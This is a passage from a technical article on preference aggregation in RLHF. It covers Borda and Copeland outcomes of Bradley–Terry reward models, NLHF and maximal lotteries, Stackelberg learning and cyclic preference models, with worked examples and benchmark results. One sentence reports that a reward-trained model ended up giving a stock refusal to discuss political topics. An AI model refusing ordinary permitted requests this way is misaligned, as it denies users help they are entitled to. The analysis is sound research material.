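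A large language model has far more features and learns them during training, so it has more freedom to fit the comparisons, but this doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Nasipuri and colleagues describe an extension by Hollender and Kraiczy, who prove that the failures persist when rewards are polynomials of limited degree. If the feature differences in the comparisons point equally in all directions, the trained reward model agrees with unanimous preferences but can still contradict majority preferences.

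If a model can give every response its own score, it again ranks the responses by Borda count. More features would correct the mistake about the copies, but not the one in the example with five people.

### One label per pair

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) reply that these failures need not occur with the data developers usually collect. They assume that, for each prompt, exactly one annotator compares every pair of responses. Different annotators may judge different pairs, and the labels may form a cycle. They prove that Bradley–Terry training then gives the majority winner the highest score, if there is one, and ranks every pair as the majority does if there is no cycle.

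This follows from the Borda result. With one label per pair, every win rate is 0 or 1, so a response's Borda count is the number of other responses it beats. A majority winner beats all n − 1 others, and every other response loses to it and so beats at most n − 2. Ordering responses by how many others they beat is called the Copeland rule.

The theorem also assumes the conditions behind the Borda result, including a separate score for each response and a label for every pair. Datasets such as MultiPref, which has about two pairs per prompt, don't label every pair if a prompt has three or more responses.

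But the main limitation is that when only one person judges each pair, the "majority" is that person's choice, which may differ from what most people prefer. Suppose we draw a different annotator at random for each pair from a population with the same proportions as the five-person example. Everyone prefers y1 to y2, so only the other two labels can vary.

| Labels | Probability | Highest score |
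|---|---|---|
| y3 beats y1 and y2 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | y3 |
| y1 beats y3 and y2 | 40% | y1 |
| y3 beats y1, y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% | All three tie |

The reward model's behavior matches the theorem in every row, but it scores y3, the population's majority winner, highest only 36% of the time, and y1 slightly more often. If one annotator judges all three pairs instead, the reward model reproduces that person's ranking, so y3 comes first 60% of the time.

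Reward models also learn from many prompts at once. Thousands of similar prompts may offer a choice between the same three kinds of answer, with one label per pair for each prompt. A model that can't distinguish these prompts will fit the overall share of labels favoring each kind in a pair, such as 60% to 40%, and again rank the kinds in Borda order. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it treats each prompt separately.

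Xiao and colleagues present their result as explaining why RLHF works well in practice, but they also call the consistency "largely incidental", because it results from the cost of collecting more labels. When a dataset has several labels per pair, they propose replacing those labels with a single majority label before training. In the example with five people, y3 would then have two wins, y1 one and y2 none, so the reward model would rank them correctly.

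They prove that this method finds the majority winner whenever every annotator ranks all the responses. It needs enough labels to identify each majority reliably, and it treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one. Ge and colleagues show that with linear rewards, training on majority labels produces a reward that matches every majority if such a linear reward exists. Otherwise, the trained reward may contradict even a unanimous preference.

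### The case for the Borda count

Choosing the majority winner may not be the right goal for a reward model. In the example, everyone ranks y1 first or second, while two of the five people rank y3 last. A developer who wants a response that is acceptable to most users might reasonably prefer y1, which the Borda count favors because it reflects how broad a response's support is.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count is, up to a constant, its average percentile in annotators' rankings. If each annotator's value for a response is the response's average value plus random noise, and the noise has the same distribution for every response, then under mild conditions ranking responses by Borda count also ranks them by average value. Bradley–Terry training then finds the response with the highest average value from comparisons alone.

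The Borda count also makes good use of limited data when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. If every pair is compared the same number of times, the responses' total wins contain all the information the data give about their scores. Replacing several labels for a pair with their majority label discards some information that could help tell the best response from a close rival.

But comparisons don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose the three people in the larger camp value y3 at 1, y1 at 0.9 and y2 at 0, while the other two value y1 at 1, y2 at 0.9 and y3 at 0. The total value is 4.7 for y1 and 3 for y3, so y1, the Borda winner, is the better choice. If instead the larger camp values y3 at 1, y1 at 0.1 and y2 at 0, and the smaller one values y1 at 1, y2 at 0.95 and y3 at 0.9, the totals are 2.3 for y1 and 4.8 for y3, so y3 is better. Everyone's rankings are the same in both cases, so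 no method that uses only comparisons can choose correctly in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the order of average value from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

The Borda count can also reward annotators for misreporting their preferences. If the three supporters of y3 falsely claimed to prefer y2 to y1, y1 would drop to 4 points and y2 would rise to 5, so y3 would win with 6.

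Averaging can be a poor choice when annotators disagree because they were given different instructions rather than because their tastes differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, and tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels. But the harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at recognizing helpful answers to ordinary prompts, so dropping the helpfulness labels wouldn't have solved the problem.

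## What to do when there is no majority winner

When majority preferences form a cycle, every response loses to another by majority vote. But a language model can give different responses at different times, and there is always some mixture of responses that no alternative beats more than half the time. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, trains a model toward such a mixture. How much this helps depends on how large the majorities in the cycle are and how often cycles occur.

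### A game between two policies

NLHF replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two responses and estimates the probability p(A, B) that a person prefers A to B. A *policy* π gives each response A a probability π(A). NLHF looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\sum_{A,B}\pi(A)\,\pi'(B)\,p(A,B)$$

Both sides have the same options, so a policy that solves this problem wins at least half the time against every opponent. Two such policies playing each other are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing alone.

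Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, this equilibrium is a single response exactly when there is a majority winner. If A is the majority winner, a policy that always gives A wins more than half the time against any other policy. If there is no majority winner, every response loses to some other response, so the equilibrium must be a mixture of responses.

The mixture has to contain at least three responses. If it contained only A and B, and A beat B, always giving A would win against the mixture more than half the time.

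### Working out the mixture

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time. Against this mixture, A is compared with itself, B and C equally often, so its win rate is (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2. B and C have the same win rate, so no response or mixture of responses can beat the equilibrium more than half the time.

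For unequal majorities, let a be A's margin over B, b be B's margin over C, and c be C's margin over A. Each response has to break even against the mixture. For A, this means that its gains against B equal its losses against C, so aπ(B) = cπ(C). For B, aπ(A) = bπ(C). Therefore

$$\pi(A):\pi(B):\pi(C) = b:c:a$$

The probability of each response is proportional to the margin between the other two. In Guilbaud's example with sixty voters, A beats B by 6 votes, B beats C by 24, and C beats A by 10. The equilibrium gives A 60% of the time, B 25% and C 15%. A appears most often because it beats B, which beats C heavily.

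### Maximal lotteries

Social choice theorists call this mixture a *maximal lottery*. Kreweras described maximal lotteries in 1965, and Fishburn studied them in the 1980s. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that NLHF's objective leads to a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two responses pick each equally often.

A maximal lottery depends only on the pairwise margins, which suits comparison data. It always picks the majority winner if there is one. Adding near-copies of a response doesn't change the total probability of that response and its copies, so paraphrases can't shift the result as they can under the Borda count. Removing a response with zero probability doesn't change the lottery. No ordinary voting rule can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule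 to satisfy versions of them.

This protection against irrelevant alternatives doesn't extend to responses in the mixture. In the cycle with two-thirds majorities, removing C makes A the majority winner, so the lottery changes from giving each response a one-third chance to always picking A, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea with a prompt that asked Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, for its favorite of three colors. They generated 2,048 comparisons from artificial populations. When the population's preferences matched the five-person example in the previous section, reward-based training almost always produced the Borda winner, and a self-play method related to NLHF almost always produced the majority winner. When the preferences formed a cycle with equal-sized camps, the model trained by self-play gave each color about a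 third of the time, while the model trained on rewards gave one arbitrary color.

### The argument for NLHF

Liu and colleagues use these facts to argue that NLHF preserves minority preferences better than reward-based training does. A language model can write so many different responses to a prompt that a majority winner is unlikely. NLHF ends with a mixture of responses whenever there is no majority winner, which by this reasoning is almost always, while reward-based training still ends with only the highest-scoring response.

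The claim that majority winners are rare is the weakest part of this argument, because it describes a small panel rather than the population it was drawn from. In the Luce model with distinct weights, the population has a majority winner and follows the Bradley–Terry model. Liu and colleagues themselves prove that RLHF and NLHF both converge to the majority winner in this case. So if the Luce model is right, the variety in responses comes from fitting chance preferences in a small panel, and it disappears with enough data. Under Impartial Culture (IC), where the population is tied on every pair, every policy is an equilibrium, including one that always gives the same response.

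The claim that reward-based training collapses to one response depends on the penalty for leaving the starting model. If π₀ is the starting model and τ is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result of RLHF is

$$\pi(A) \propto \pi_0(A)\,e^{r(A)/\tau}$$

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) points out that this reweights the starting model's responses without eliminating any. A one-point lead in score multiplies a response's odds against another by about 2.7 if τ = 1, and by about 22,000 if τ = 0.1. Liu and colleagues analyze the limit as τ goes to zero, where only the highest-scoring response remains.

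Experiments do use small penalties. Pásztor and colleagues tried weights from 0.001 to 0.1 and chose 0.001 for every method. Their reward-trained model ended up giving a stock reply that it couldn't discuss political topics. Small penalties also explain the arbitrary color in the experiment above. With about 683 comparisons per pair, the usual large-sample formula implies that chance alone makes the fitted scores of two equally popular colors differ by about 0.06 points. When τ = 0.01, that difference makes one color about 400 times as likely as the other. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually stop training before it converges, so the collapse is partial in practice.

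A penalty also brings NLHF closer to RLHF. Koriyama and Liang split pairwise preferences into a part that score differences can explain and a remainder. If the remainder is zero, the two methods have the same solution. If it is small relative to the penalty weight τ, the NLHF solution is approximately the RLHF solution plus a correction proportional to the remainder. The reward here is a response's average advantage over responses from the starting model. If we measure advantage by win rate, this is the weighted Borda count of the previous section. In a cycle with two-thirds majorities, the remainder is 1/6. The ratio of the remainder to τ is then 0.17 for τ = 1 but 167 for τ = 0.001, so the approximation does not apply to penalties as small as those in Pásztor and colleagues' experiments.

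### Whose preferences the mixture preserves

Even a true equilibrium mixture can leave minorities poorly served. If 51% of people prefer A to every other response, NLHF always outputs A, and the other 49% are no better off than they would be with a reward model that ranked A first.

The proportions in a mixture can differ greatly from the sizes of the groups. Suppose three camps with 45%, 30% and 25% of the population rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB. By a formula from Pásztor and colleagues, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of 1 minus twice the share of the camp that ranks it second. That is 50% for A, 10% for B and 40% for C, so the 25% camp gets its favorite four times as often as the 30% camp.

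The equilibrium can also leave out a group's favorite response. Liu and colleagues give a table of majorities in which four responses all belong to one cycle, but the only equilibrium leaves one of them out. Three annotators with the rankings DABC, BCDA and CABD produce these majorities. In the equilibrium, A, B and C each appear a third of the time and D never appears. D is the favorite of one of the three annotators, while A, which appears as often as B and C, is nobody's favorite.

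With three equal camps, the mixture is fair because everyone has the same chance of getting their first, second or third choice. But the average person does no better than if the model always gave A, which would always give a third of people their favorite and another third their last choice. The mixture spreads the disappointment more evenly by choosing responses at random, without finding out what each person wants.

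### The cost of choosing one response

If a developer chooses one response anyway, we can measure how bad the choice is by the largest share of annotators who prefer any one alternative. For the equilibrium mixture, this share is 50%. In a cycle of three, each response loses to exactly one other, so the best choice is the response that loses by the smallest margin.

Under IC, the developer can pick a response that loses by very little, because the majorities in a cycle are so narrow. For a large panel of m annotators, the three margins around a cycle are jointly normal with standard deviation √m and correlations of −1/3. The smallest margin, averaged over the cases where all three are positive, is 0.18√m, or about six votes among 1,000 annotators. About 503 of the 1,000 would therefore prefer a particular alternative to the developer's pick, and 497 would not.

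With three equal rotated camps, two thirds of annotators prefer the same alternative to whichever response the developer picks. This is the worst case for three responses. Each annotator agrees with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so the three shares add up to at most 200% and the smallest is at most two thirds. With n responses, at least one is the favorite of 1/n of the annotators or more, so at most (n − 1)/n of them can prefer another response to it. Equal rotated camps reach this limit too, so with ten responses and ten camps, 90% of annotators prefer the same alternative to whichever response the developer picks.

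| Preferences | Best single response | Share who prefer a particular alternative |
|---|---|---|
| IC, cycle among 1,000 annotators | The one that loses most narrowly | 50.3% on average |
| Guilbaud's sixty voters | B | 55% |
| Three equal rotated camps | Any | 67% |
| Ten equal rotated camps | Any | 90% |

Counting cycles without measuring the size of their majorities can therefore be misleading. With three responses and 1,000 annotators, IC produces a cycle 8.8% of the time. In those cycles, the majority that prefers another response to the best choice is 0.29 percentage points above half. Averaged over all prompts, including those without a cycle, this excess is 0.025 points. If annotators split equally among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the excess is 16.7 points, so one such prompt in about 660 would add as much to the average as all the cycles that IC produces.

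Ordinary reward training doesn't always find the best single response. It does for Guilbaud's voters, because B has both the highest Borda count and the narrowest defeat. But if the other two margins were swapped, so that B beat C by 10 votes and C beat A by 24, the reward model would rank C first, even though 35 of the 60 voters would prefer B to C. B would still be the better choice, since only 33 would prefer A to B.

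Pásztor and colleagues designed Stackelberg learning to make this kind of choice. One policy, the Leader, gives a response, and a second, the Follower, sees it and tries to improve on it. Without a penalty, the Leader's best strategy is to give the response opposed by the smallest majority, and the Follower answers with the one that beats it. A user with unusual tastes can then move around the cycle by asking again. With three equal camps, two random draws from the NLHF mixture include the user's favorite 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. The Leader and Follower reach it 67% of the time in two responses and always in three.

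### Experiments with models that can represent cycles

The general preference model of Zhang and colleagues gives each response a vector instead of a single score. In two dimensions, the winner of a pair depends on the angle from one vector to the other, so three responses whose vectors are 120 degrees apart form a cycle. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of this model.

They tested it on the four CyclicPreference datasets, which they built from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI ratings of responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Their model predicted 100% of the labels, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. No set of scores can match more than two of the three labels in a cycle, so a Bradley–Terry model can predict at most 67%. It came close to that limit on three of the four datasets, although they compare its results to random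 guessing.

They then trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, where a model must pick the better of two responses. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained both kinds of model and tested them on a newer benchmark, RewardBench 2. They also added a hybrid that sums a Bradley–Terry score difference and a cyclic term. The hybrid addresses a geometric problem with the general preference model. In two dimensions, a vector can beat only vectors within half a circle, but the vectors in a cycle go all the way around the circle, so the model needs more dimensions to represent a majority winner above a cycle.

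| Test and base model | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | 74.9% | 80.3–82.3% | – |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B | 90.6% | 91.4–91.9% | – |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 55.3–56.4% | 57.1–57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 8B | 70.1% | 69.7–70.1% | 70.7–71.0% |

(Ranges cover models with different numbers of dimensions.)

The gain of up to seven points on RewardBench can't come from predicting cycles, because each prompt has only two responses, and two responses can't form a cycle. It is more likely that the model is more flexible or easier to train. On RewardBench 2, the general preference model has almost no advantage. The hybrid does slightly better, but its lead is about as large as the effect of minor design choices. When Huang and colleagues removed individual components, the average score changed by between −1.1 and +0.6 points,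 and the best Llama result, 71.3%, came from a version with one component removed.

The hybrid's cyclic term may not be purely cyclic either. Its vectors must average to zero for it to carry no information about overall quality. In one trained model, Huang and colleagues found that the vectors, each of length 1, averaged about (0.13, −0.51). They acknowledge that the term may capture some transitive preferences.

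The effect on trained language models is also hard to attribute to cycles. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of preference model in 12 settings on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares responses with those of a reference model. Their model led to a higher win rate than Bradley–Terry in all 12, but also to longer responses, which AI judges tend to favor. After a correction for length, it did worse than Bradley–Terry in 10 of the 12.

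Huang and colleagues report better results. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts that also uses an AI judge, a language model trained with their full method won 46.8% of comparisons, versus 40.9% with a Bradley–Terry reward and 42.1% with the general preference model. But the full method changes the weights of the hybrid's two parts during training. In round t, it multiplies the score difference by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic term by 1 − 1/√t. Training lasts three rounds, so the cyclic term has weights of 0, 0.29 and 0.42. When the preference model was built on Gemma 2B, this schedule scored 1.75 points higher on AlpacaEval than constant weights of 1, which use more of the cyclic term.

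In their work on Stackelberg learning, Pásztor and colleagues built a preference model from human ratings of five qualities in the HelpSteer2 dataset. They trained a separate reward model for each quality and gave each model one vote. With 20 responses per prompt, the majority preferences contained a cycle on 57% of prompts. These cycles reflect conflicts between qualities, like the conflicts between benchmark metrics described earlier, not between people. The proportion isn't especially high, since the majority preferences of three annotators ranking 20 responses at random would contain a cycle at least 87% of the time, by the bound from groups of six.

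Starting from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, NLHF beat reward-based training in 61% of comparisons, as judged by the same preference model that guided NLHF. The Leader tied with NLHF, and the Follower, which sees a draft first, beat it 59% of the time. With larger models, the Follower only roughly tied with NLHF, winning 51% of comparisons at 1.5 billion parameters and 49% at 3 billion, while the Leader's win rate against NLHF fell to 38% and 36%.

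NLHF's lead over reward-based training grew to about 80% in the larger models, but the two methods had different goals. Reward training maximized the average of the five scores, so qualities with large scores counted for more. The test counted how many of the five qualities favored each response. In the smallest model, reward training did very well on brevity and simplicity but won only 32% of comparisons on helpfulness against the untrained model. A reward that gave each quality equal influence might have closed much of the gap without representing any cycles.

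None of these experiments used cycles known to come from human majorities. Researchers could test whether such cycles matter by comparing the methods separately on prompts with and without a well-supported human cycle, giving the Bradley–Terry model the same capacity and training data. If the gain were as large on prompts without cycles, it would have to come from something other than the ability to represent cycles.
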